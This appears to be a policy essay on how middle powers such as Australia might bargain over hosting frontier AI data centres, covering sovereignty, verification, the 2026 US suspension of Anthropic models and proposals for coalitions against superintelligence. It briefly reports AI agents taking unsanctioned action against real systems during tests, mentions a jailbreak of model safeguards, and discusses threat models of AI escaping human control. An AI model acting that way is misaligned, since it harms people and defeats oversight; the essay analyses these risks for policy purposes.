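# Sovereignty and AI safety for middle powers that host frontier compute

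## Middle powers, frontier compute, sovereignty and verification

Several countries that do not lead in artificial intelligence now host, or hope to host, the very large data centres in which American companies train and run their most advanced models. When a foreign company wants land, a grid connection and a permit for one of these sites, the government has to decide what to ask for in return, and on whose behalf. The site's neighbours will share their power and water with it. National firms and ministries want a guarantee that they can keep using the best models. A model trained there could also harm people in countries that had no part in the deal.

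Australia faces such a decision. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, signed its first Australian lease, for a planned 2.16-gigawatt campus near Brisbane that should begin work in 2027 (Kanchwala, 2026, *Anthropic Secures Huge Deal For Australia AI Data Centre*). That capacity is roughly the output of two nuclear power plants. The Western Downs Digital Park, which Anthropic backs, cleared its federal check on 25 November, but the local council had not yet decided at the time of the report (Sean, 2026, *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*).

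A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic influence, other than the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI. Definitions differ on which states qualify. Chatham House, the London institute, counts countries that cannot compete with those two but still want to influence how the world builds, uses and governs AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead counts jurisdictions that have influence in AI markets or rule-making but no frontier developer. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria. It also includes France and Canada, because the model developers based there, Mistral and Cohere, fall below the frontier on estimated training compute.

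Frontier compute means the large clusters of specialised chips that train and run the most capable models. The host is the country where a data centre stands, whoever owns it. The operator is the company that runs the hardware, which may not be the company whose models run on it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, lists Amazon as the owner of the cluster that Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, Indiana, and Oracle as the owner of OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas. The landlord, the operator and the model developer may therefore be three different companies, and a promise to the host government from one of them does not automatically bind the others.

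### Training and inference

To train a model, a developer feeds it text and other data, measures the error in its predictions, adjusts billions of numerical settings to reduce that error, and repeats this for weeks or months. All the chips work on the same model and must keep exchanging results, so developers place them close together and connect them with very fast links. South Korea's A.X K1 model is at the modest end of the scale. A consortium under SK Telecom trained it on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest site on Epoch AI's list, has the computing power of nearly 1.5 million H100 chips, roughly a thousand times as much. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the largest single site has doubled every seven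 months since August 2024.

Inference means running the finished model for its users. Each request is a small, separate job, so an operator can spread the work over many cities. Operators often have reason to do this because users get faster answers from a nearby site, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains.

A host country has more bargaining power after a data centre is built than before. Before construction, developers can place training wherever power is available soonest, because no customer waits on it, so potential hosts compete with one another. Once the site exists, leaving means finding another huge supply of electricity and waiting for the connection. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), estimates that even a 100-megawatt data centre takes 22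 months from project approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. Brookings, writing from an American perspective, warns that host states could gain leverage that would be difficult to unwind.

The need to replace chips limits a host country's hold over a developer. Chips and other computing equipment make up about 80 per cent of a data centre's capital cost, according to a Bank of America estimate cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, and companies replace that equipment every three to six years. A developer that falls out with its host would have to leave the substation behind, but it could install its next generation of chips in another country.

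A site can also switch between training and inference. The same chips can train a model in March and serve customers in October, and developers also use inference in research on their next models. Analysts disagree about how the balance between the two is changing. Brookings quotes the International Energy Agency's view that AI's energy use has "shifted decisively from training to inference", and contrasts this with a 2025 study by the Electric Power Research Institute and Epoch AI that found the trend unclear. A government that approves a site for inference will want a way to check whether it is later used for training.

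### Three kinds of sovereignty

The label "sovereign AI" now covers quite different ambitions. CNAS counts 185 government-backed projects under it, most of them for infrastructure. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a policy paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, distinguishes three claims grouped under the label.

Infrastructure sovereignty is control over data centres and cloud services. One example is Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, a $3.54 billion project with more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, meant to keep sensitive government data inside the emirate. According to CNAS, the American company Oracle operates it.

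Capability sovereignty is the ability to train advanced models at home. One example is A.X K1, a model that the South Korean government supported to reduce its reliance on foreign models. The consortium trained it from scratch, though on American chips. Competing at the frontier would cost far more. In the podcast series *Compute in Australia*, Walker cites an estimate of $500 billion over four years for a coalition of middle powers, about twelve times Australia's annual defence budget.

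Regulatory sovereignty is a country's right to set the rules for AI used there. In July 2026 Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, signalled mandatory rules for large data centres, including a duty to put as much power into the grid as they take out, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). His department then sought views on AI training and large data centres in *Getting it right* (PM&C, 2026). The proposed standards also cover the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). Australia will be unusual if these safety standards become binding on developers. Across twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and that no jurisdiction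 outside the European Union had a binding duty on developers to have their models evaluated.

Stauffacher thinks that infrastructure sovereignty is fairly compatible with international cooperation, and that most of the friction comes from the race to train models and from conflicting national rules. That seems right for a cluster that the state controls. A foreign company's cluster fits his scheme less well. It is on national soil, but the state does not control it, the models trained on it belong to someone else, and national rules cover it only if the government has written them to do so. Any sovereignty a country gains from hosting has to come from the terms it negotiates.

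### Safety and verification

For frontier compute, "AI safety" means preventing severe misuse, such as help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack, and loss of control, in which a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. This is narrower than the everyday use of the term, which also covers problems like biased hiring software and chatbots that give bad medical advice. Stauffacher sets a similar scope, arguing that severe misuse and loss of control cross borders by nature.

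Small versions of the second danger have already occurred. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten test runs. An agent with an internet connection can reach a target in another country as easily as one in its own. So a host has to worry about harm to its own population from models trained anywhere, as well as harm to people elsewhere from models trained on its territory.

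Verifying a claim about how AI is developed or used means checking it without relying on the word of the party that made it. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* compares this to banks checking a new customer's identity and airlines having to check passenger lists. In a data centre, the claim might be that a cluster ran only inference last month, or that a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A state's verification capacity is the staff, legal powers, equipment and methods it needs to check such claims.

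Compute is a promising place to start verification because it is physical, unlike a model file or an algorithm, which anyone can copy. A site that draws a gigawatt of electricity cannot stay hidden for long. Epoch AI already estimates the power and computing capacity of 99 sites from satellite images, permits and knowledge of how companies build data centres. It estimates that its database still covers only about 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30 to 79 per cent. Satellite images can show how big a site is, but not what its chips are computing. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks outsiders can establish some of this, including how an operator divides its computing between training and inference, now or in the near future, by methods that range from human audits to changes in the hardware. It does not think present techniques can reliably verify the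 inner workings of a model.

### Where frontier compute stands

Most AI compute is in the United States. Customs records and production data suggest that the United States has received 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which leaves roughly 18 per cent for all other countries combined. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new compute at 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. CNAS puts the combined US and Chinese share at 90 per cent, but that figure comes from a 2025 count of known clusters, and Epoch AI's estimate is newer and broader.

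Ownership is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. American companies also run much of the compute in other countries. The five largest known sites are all in the United States. The European Union has less than 5 per cent of high-performance AI compute, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together have less computing power than New Carlisle alone.

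Among middle powers, the Gulf states have the largest plans. OpenAI's Stargate project in the United Arab Emirates is planned to reach five gigawatts, Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to AI infrastructure there, and xAI has announced a 500-megawatt site in Saudi Arabia. All of this was still under construction in spring 2026, according to Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat*. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes a mutual dependence in which Washington relies on the Gulf to expand AI quickly and the Gulf relies on American technology to diversify its economies. War has made the arrangement look riskier. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the region. The Carnegie study's model of what a data centre would be worth to its owner still ranks the Emirates first of ten countries, but that ranking excludes the war, and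 a prolonged conflict would push them down to sixth.

Australia starts from much further behind, with only three data centres above 100 megawatts at the end of March 2026, according to Walker. As planned, the Brisbane campus would draw more power than any AI data centre now known to be running. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the gigawatt projects in Australia and France, once open, to match at best what the industry's leaders built years earlier.

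Canada has cheap power and a cool climate, and it ranks in the top five of the same Carnegie model. Chatham House puts investment commitments in the United Kingdom at more than £14 billion, but some projects there may wait five years or more for a grid connection. Japan stands out more as an investor. Together, Japan and the Emirates account for nearly two-thirds of the sovereign AI spending that governments have disclosed, though CNAS cautions that such totals mix announced plans with money already spent. Hydropower makes Norway attractive, and OpenAI announced a site near Narvik in July 2025.

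### Three views of what a host should want

People who put sovereignty first think a middle power's most urgent task is to secure infrastructure and dependable access to frontier models, because another government could cut that access off. Hosting compute gives the country bargaining power, but they would be reluctant to use it to demand safety conditions that might drive the investor away.

People who put international limits first reply that national control protects nobody from a dangerous model trained abroad. They want middle powers to use their diplomatic influence to win binding rules on only the most extreme risks, and to leave most other AI policy to each state.

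The remaining view is that verification serves both sovereignty and safety, since a state that can check what foreign AI systems do on its soil gains some control over them now and can supply evidence for a treaty later. Its supporters think a host state should ask for inspection rights while a company still needs a permit, and build up the staff and equipment to use those rights.

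## The case for putting sovereignty first

People who want a middle power to secure its own access to AI before anything else usually start with 12 June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, as Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) explains, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

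Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying system. Fable 5 was the public version, with safeguards against misuse for tasks such as hacking, while Mythos 5 went to a smaller group with some of those safeguards lifted. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, calls the order the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and said the one it had seen exposed only minor software flaws that rival models could also find.

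Access came back in stages. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organisations, according to the Free Press Journal. A Commerce Department letter quoted by Tech Policy Press dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an attached list and for their foreign employees. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 June that Commerce had relaxed the controls, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, confirmed it. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, almost nineteen days after it went offline. Washington had meanwhile asked OpenAI to offer its new GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

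The order's legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company, without public notice, that it needs a licence for a certain kind of export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Commerce cited concerns military-intelligence users in a fixed set of countries, including Russia and China, yet the order applied to all foreigners. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology, but it is unclear whether answering a prompt exports anything. Under the rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. A user of Fable 5 receives only the model's replies, not its weights (the learned numbers that make it work), and Commerce has in the past treated cloud computing as a service outside these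 rules. Commerce's best counterargument is probably that a rival can acquire some of the technology through ordinary use, by training its own model on a stronger model's replies, a practice called distillation. Lawfare called the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

These doubts did little to help anyone abroad. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but complied the same evening. The lawsuit that the *Harvard Law Review* essay mentions reached a court on 23 June, eleven days into the cut-off.

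### The reaction among allies

The leaders of the G7 met in France the following week. Emmanuel Macron called the American reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the Grenada Chronicle, but he also saw the episode as a wake-up call about the dangers of AI. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI takes centre stage at G7* that Thomas Regnier, the European Commission's spokesman on technology sovereignty, accepted that powerful models might need restrictions but objected to treating trusted partners like everyone else. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Nolan (2026) reports both remarks in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, and Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the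 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models* describes similar alarm in Canada and the Netherlands. The French AI and Digital Council (2026) thought the American idea of digital sovereignty had come to resemble the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control over companies.

Many of these politicians assumed that Washington had meant to send its allies a message. In *The Moonshot*, written within days of the order, Anton Leicht (2026) instead thinks the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his reading, the harm to foreign users was incidental. Later testimony fits this account. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).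 If Leicht is right, diplomacy will be harder than if the order had been a threat, because the administration did not have allies in mind and so was not seeking any concession they could offer.

The term "kill switch" overstates what happened in June. Claude Opus 4.8 and other companies' models kept working, so most users had to use the next-best model for less than three weeks. People who put sovereignty first care more about the precedent. A hospital or an army that had built its systems around the best model would have had no say in the decision and no warning.

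### Managed dependence

Most analysts in this camp do not expect middle powers to escape dependence on American models. In *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, Joshi (2026) concludes from the cases of India and the United Arab Emirates that complete sovereignty is unrealistic for most countries. The practical aim is therefore to make dependence safer.

Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, an essay from before the cut-off, gives the reasons for wanting the best models at all. Firms with weaker AI may lose to foreign rivals with stronger AI, especially where margins are thin. Officials may drown in AI-written filings and lawsuits if they cannot process them with tools of similar quality. Criminals and hostile states will have models close to the frontier, because they will steal them, jailbreak them or download open ones. He then separates three ways in which a foreign supplier can let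 a country down:

- **It can raise prices or degrade the service.** The remedy is to keep the ability to switch suppliers.
- **It can ration supply.** Computing power is scarce, and a company might prefer to use it for training or for customers at home. Nobody can stockpile AI, so an importer should buy inference from data centres in several countries and keep some on its own soil.
- **It can cut the country off.** A country that ran its whole economy on home-built models to guard against this would ruin itself in peacetime. Leicht recommends secure domestic data centres for national security work, with contracts to run foreign models in them, and a second-rank developer such as France's Mistral as a shared fallback among allies.

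He thought an outright cut-off would be a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporter's credibility. The US government then imposed such a cut-off over a suspected jailbreak.

This strategy now rests on compute-for-access deals, in which a country provides land, power and permits for data centres and the developer guarantees it the use of frontier models in return. Forethought argues that data centres abroad give developers electricity and also strengthen their bargaining position with their own government.

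Janet Egan, who works on technology and national security at CNAS, explained her version to Walker (2026), in *The Geostrategic Case for Compute in Australia*. She breaks sovereignty down into three aims. A country should have access to frontier AI that others cannot easily cut off, it should capture some of the value, and it should be able to influence where the technology goes. A host could pursue these by asking for three kinds of access:

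- **Models.** The developer undertakes to keep its frontier models available to the host's citizens.
- **Computing power.** The developer sets aside a small share of the site for public-interest research by people outside the company. Egan worries that rising prices will otherwise shut those researchers out.
- **Information.** The national AI safety institute works closely with the developers that operate in the country.

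Egan has not worked out the enforcement in detail. She suggests either a large financial penalty if a company fails to provide access, or terms that let it use the site and its electricity only while it keeps the promise. Neither would bind the American government, which could still order the company to break its promise. But she expects that a company facing such losses would lobby hard in Washington on the host's behalf. She compares this to Pine Gap, the joint intelligence base in central Australia, which gives Americans a standing reason to include Australians in their discussions. She thinks few people in Washington remember to include Australia in frontier AI, though nobody there wants to exclude it.

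Walker raised the objection that if Australia closed a site to punish a breach, Washington might retaliate over trade or security instead of giving way. Egan agreed that this was a real danger. She gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. If the Netherlands withheld them, she would expect a trade war that the United States would probably win. So she wants a host to exert influence gently, as a valued partner, and avoid confrontation.

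The events of June suggest that hosting would give a country only limited influence. Anthropic already had strong commercial reasons to restore foreign access and told the government publicly that the order was mistaken, but the models stayed off for weeks. A host country would have given the company one more argument. The partial reopening on 26 June supports Egan's case better, because it worked through a list of approved organisations. A country that trains part of America's next generation of models has a better claim to a place on such a list than one that only buys subscriptions.

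### Training or inference

Egan and Leicht differ on which kind of data centre a country should seek. Egan says Leicht has favoured inference, because a country needs to use models and it matters little who trained them or where. She prefers training, because only a few countries can host it, whereas a country that hosts inference is easy to replace. She told Walker that companies still put between a third and a half of their computing spending into training and research, and that they gain more by expanding an existing training site than by dividing the work among countries. She also said Leicht had recently become more interested in training.

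Much of the disagreement comes from people having different risks in mind. Domestic inference capacity protects a country against rationing because the chips are already there and serving its users. Training capacity gives the country something to bargain with when a government or company is deciding whom to include. Neither would have kept Fable 5 running for Australians in June, since the order depended on the user's nationality and applied inside and outside the United States. A government with a secure local copy of the weights might be better placed. Egan cites an American precedent in Lawrence Livermore, the nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs OpenAI's model on its own supercomputer. A foreign government would need the company's agreement, and the US government could well treat a transfer of weights as an export. The *Harvard Law Review* essay doubts that chatting with a model is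 an export but accepts that access to the weights probably is.

The sharpest attack on compute-for-access comes from people who also put sovereignty first. Cristina Caffarra is a competition economist who founded the Eurostack Industry Initiative, which promotes European technology. In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), she ridicules the idea that Europe must offer American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks in the hope of access, and calls integration with their laboratories a recipe for further capture. Her objection is strong where a government pays for the data centre and receives only a promise, but weaker where the company pays for everything, as Egan proposes.

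### National and pooled capability

A country can also try to depend less on the Americans. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the cut-off, describes four approaches. One of them, alignment, is the same as managed dependence.

A country *aligns* when it commits fully to one superpower's technology in exchange for preferential treatment. The Emirates did this as the first international partner in OpenAI's Stargate programme. Chatham House calls aligning a bet that the superpower will remain willing and able to provide access, and advises governments to put the terms in writing, including the conditions for suspending them. The June order covered Emiratis along with every other foreign nationality.

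A country can *specialise* by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has with ASML and Taiwan with the chipmaker TSMC. Choosing the right niche ten years ahead is difficult, and keeping it can be just as hard. Britain let Google buy the AI company DeepMind in 2014, which Chatham House now considers a major strategic loss.

Countries that *share* pool their money, computing power and negotiating weight, as the European Union does with supercomputers. This makes it harder for a superpower to isolate one member. But Chatham House expects the Union to fall short of the frontier and most of its members to keep relying on American cloud companies.

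A country *hedges* when it combines several foreign suppliers with home-grown systems where independence matters most. Japan uses American chips and cloud services but also pays for Japanese-language models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, make hedging cheaper. Hedging still takes skilled procurement staff and can make every supplier suspicious.

Brookings develops the sharing approach into what it calls modular sovereignty. Countries would pool what requires scale, such as large training runs and data centres, and keep national control over how they use the results. Brookings advises them not to spend heavily on another general-purpose chatbot, because Chinese open-weight models come close to the frontier and cost almost nothing to obtain. It sees a better opening in AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care who controls the system and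 which courts have authority over the operator. Its leading example is Japan's Noetra project, which has 44 investors and is developing models for robots. Noetra will run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips, however, so Washington could still restrict its supply.

Brookings expects the United States to pressure any such group of middle powers. It could attach licence conditions to chips, or hint that security relationships were at stake. In August, Reuters reported a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip and mineral supply chains that the European Union had joined in June. Under the draft, members could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was China's new AI cooperation organisation, but the wording could also cover a middle-power group. It is unclear whether the department will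 send the letter.

Money is the other obstacle. Brookings estimates that its comparatively modest programme would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories", backed by at most €10 billion of public money. By comparison, five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion this year.

### Leicht's case for all or nothing

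Leicht thinks most talk of independent capability avoids the question of what it would really take. In *The Moonshot* he works out what a serious attempt to match the American frontier would require. The most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. The coalition would set up a new company, run like an American laboratory, and fund it largely from national treasuries. Members could not withdraw the money they committed, so that Washington could not buy them off one at a time.

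His total is about $500 billion over four years. He claims only that the individual figures are of the right order of magnitude.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and 5 to 6 gigawatts of data centres | $275–300 billion |
| Compensation and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including researchers hired from American laboratories | $65 billion |
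| Computing power rented before the new sites open | $25 billion |
| Buying existing European and Canadian AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

The chips would still come from Nvidia, an American company, and Washington could block the sale. Leicht proposes that the coalition threaten to respond by withholding chip-printing machines and other supplies Nvidia depends on, which would give Nvidia a reason to lobby for the project. Egan warns against such hard use of leverage, and Brookings also argues against using these supplies to apply pressure. Leicht admits that the plan is very risky and would use up most of middle powers' leverage.

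He rejects the cheaper option of a national "fast follower", a developer that stays a few months behind the leaders, because he argues it would not give a country independence. If Washington restricts access to frontier models, followers can no longer study or distil them, and a second-best model is little use against an adversary who has the best. If Washington does not restrict access, importing models is cheaper than building them.

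This argument is persuasive about a permanent lockdown, but it does not cover the kind of cut-off that occurred. A model some months behind the frontier is a useful reserve during a three-week interruption, and Leicht himself recommended one in *Import Imperatives*. Such a reserve would not make anyone independent, but it costs far less than $500 billion. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, goes further: she told Nolan that if the gap is only a few percentage points, closing it may not justify the cost of a race, and that Europe should build smaller and more efficient models.

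Leicht does not expect the project to happen. He presents it both as a plan and to show why it would fail, and he returns at the end to access deals and American investment. He thinks managed dependence is the realistic policy and that governments should stop calling it sovereignty.

### When each strategy pays

These disagreements depend on forecasts. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil for the Carnegie Endowment, reduces the forecasts to two questions: how fast the frontier will move, and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. The answers combine into four worlds, called Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

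In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. A few American companies have systems that nobody can copy, and the US government has the motive and the means to restrict them. Winter-Levy and his co-authors see the first signs of this world in June's events. They suggest that some countries seek a position in the supply chain, or another form of mutual dependence, that makes the United States reluctant to exclude them. Compute-for-access is worth most here, provided that training sites are hard to replace. Leicht's moonshot is also worth most here for any country that can pay for it, while fast followers do badly.

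If the gap were large and progress slower, the same rationing would remain, but governments would have time to negotiate treaties, build power stations and train staff before the next generation of models arrived. Pooled projects that need five years to organise would then look more reasonable.

If the best models are only slightly better than free ones, a promise of access to them is a poor return for a gigawatt of electricity. Hedging with open models then works well, as does the industrial programme that Brookings proposes. Countries gain most from using AI well, and *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) describes this as the race that middle powers can win. If progress is also fast, countries that are slow to adopt AI suffer even when nobody has denied them access.

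The size of the gap is therefore the key figure to track. In August, Walker estimated that the fast followers were about four months behind the public frontier, and Egan added two or three months to account for unreleased models. She expects the gap to widen because American companies will get better at preventing distillation, AI may speed up its own development, and China may stop publishing its strongest models. She would change her mind if thieves kept stealing model weights, if progress stalled, or if Chinese developers kept pace without distillation.

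A government has to choose a strategy before it knows how AI will develop. The Carnegie paper argues that leverage over the supply chain helps in almost every scenario, and helps most in those where AI most threatens middle powers. Hosting data centres gives a country less leverage than the Netherlands gets from ASML, because several countries can offer sites but only the Netherlands has a company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

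### What the strategies imply for safety

Egan argues that hosting compute gives a country influence over AI safety. She told Walker that AI companies are engaging well with Australia's new AI Safety Institute because they hope to build there, and that she expects this to fade once they have chosen another country. While companies still hope to build in a country, it could ask them for incident reports and for information about the models they use internally, which are the most capable and least safeguarded. Without hosting, she says, Australia could write the best rules in the world and not affect the course of AI, because its market is too small for companies to need it.

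Britain's experience suggests that a country with expertise can gain some of these benefits without hosting frontier compute. Britain has little of it, but according to Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. The work gave British officials early knowledge of the model, but the cut-off still applied to British users.

Those who want middle powers to build their own systems tend to present safety as a selling point. Leicht thinks a publicly funded laboratory could gain political legitimacy by avoiding the addictive products and hurried job losses that make American developers unpopular. Brookings says safety is one reason a hospital or a rail network might pay more for a system from a trusted country. Both are mostly describing good products. A coalition laboratory would do less to prevent severe misuse and loss of control, and it might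 increase those risks by adding another competitor at the frontier. Under Leicht's plan, each member government would appoint a "czar" to raise its safety and security concerns with the laboratory, but the czar would also have to warn the government when it came too close to slowing the laboratory down.

Some politicians see safety as a distraction. Nolan reports that after the cut-off Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister, criticised Britain for putting safety ahead of competitive AI capacity. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said that AI capability was the central question for national security.

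Leicht makes a more careful argument against middle-power rules that try to restrain frontier development. Leicht holds that these countries' safety from AI-powered threats depends on access to the best foreign defences. The leading developers work elsewhere, so one middle power's rules will hardly slow them, but the rules may persuade a developer to withhold a model or build in another country. Attackers will still have stolen or open models close to the frontier. The country would face the same danger with weaker defences, and would have lost whatever influence the developer's presence gave it.

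The best reply is that better AI protects a country from some dangers more than others. It helps against hackers, and Egan expects defenders to gain the advantage there after a bad year or two. She is much less hopeful about biology, where a single engineered pathogen could do enormous harm, and subscribing to a better model does not make a country safe from one. A subscription also wouldn't help much if a developer lost control of a system. The premise that outside rules have no effect is too strong as well, since even Brookings, which is skeptical of regulation without capability, concedes that access to the European market has changed how large American companies behave.

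Safety and access do not always conflict. Washington cut off Fable 5 because officials doubted its safeguards. When it came back, Anthropic said that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong", according to the Free Press Journal. An ally with a competent institute could contribute similar evidence in the next dispute, but it would need the testing and reporting rights that a sovereignty-first government might be tempted to trade away. Testing and reporting duties place little burden on a developer and do not slow its research. The reply is harder to make for a cap on training, because a developer can move the work abroad unless the cap also applies there.

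## The case for putting international limits on AI first

Access deals, shared fallbacks and pooled laboratories all depend on other countries still being able to bargain with the United States when its AI is far stronger than it is now. People who put international limits first doubt that they will be. They are concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI that is much smarter than humans at every intellectual task. They argue that a power that built it and kept control of it would no longer need to honour its promises, and that those promises would also be worthless if the power lost control. A country that hosts data centres could therefore lose its independence even if it had negotiated excellent terms for them.

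### How sovereignty depends on safety

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* describes a race between the United States and China in which AI systems become able to do all the main steps of AI research. The country with the best AI then also improves its AI fastest, and its lead grows until it has a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to overcome every other state. The race can end with one superpower dominating the rest. It can also end in a devastating war, if the superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival's research programme while it still can. In a third outcome, the AI escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power over its own future.

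Middle powers have little influence over which of these happens. They can ally with one superpower and hope it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy works only if the patron builds superintelligence first, keeps control of it and avoids a major war. Even then, the ally has no recourse if the patron later violates its sovereignty. Compute-for-access is a version of this strategy, because the host helps one side win and then relies on its goodwill.

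*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes the argument using concepts from international relations. Scholars in that field call the present system anarchy because no government stands above the states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace this anarchy with a hierarchy and put itself at the top, or an AI that nobody controlled might take the top position instead.

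Rendall and colleagues discuss preventive war, in which a state that feared losing the AI race would strike its rival's data centres. They find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival over research that looks harmless, though they think the danger would grow if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself. Hosts face a particular problem, because a training cluster in a country without nuclear weapons would be less risky to attack. An alliance with the United States offers some protection, but it did not stop Iranian drones from hitting Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

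The argument's weakest point is its assumption that a lead in AI becomes unlimited power. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks states could protect their nuclear deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Other analysts expect espionage to erase any lead, or procurement and production to slow down even brilliant inventions. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* says the gap between middle powers and great powers may indeed widen, but predicts that the leaders will go on depending on other countries' resources, so middle powers would still have something to bargain with. The geopolitical model's predictions are also less certain if progress stalls before AI can automate its own development.

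Experts are divided on loss of control as well. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. A review of the evidence from the same year found it hard to be extremely confident either way. But the case for limits does not require certainty, because a government that puts the chance of disaster at one in ten already has good reason to act. It could not protect itself through the terms of a data centre lease.

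### A coalition to deter superintelligence

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a follow-up to the geopolitical model by the same team, proposes a binding agreement that could start without either superpower.

Members would place comprehensive export controls on AI hardware and software and restrict imports of AI services from non-members. They would agree in advance on red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would start with tighter export controls and rise through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose them together, so the offender could not concentrate its retaliation on one country. In extreme cases, members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would let them claim a right of self-defence.

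The agreement would take effect once its signatories represented at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and at least 20 per cent of its population. The population requirement is harder to meet. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, Australia and South Korea together produce more than a fifth of the world's output but have less than a tenth of its people. To meet it, they would need India or many other populous countries to join.

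After that, the plan relies on trade to attract members. Each new member makes staying out more expensive, because non-members lose another supplier and another market. Eventually one superpower might see that it could badly weaken the other by joining, and the last holdout would be isolated from almost the whole world economy.

The coalition would press states to join a separate scheme for verifying how chips are used, and would not do the checking itself. For this scheme, the plan suggests Articles IV to IX of a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the dangers of superintelligence.

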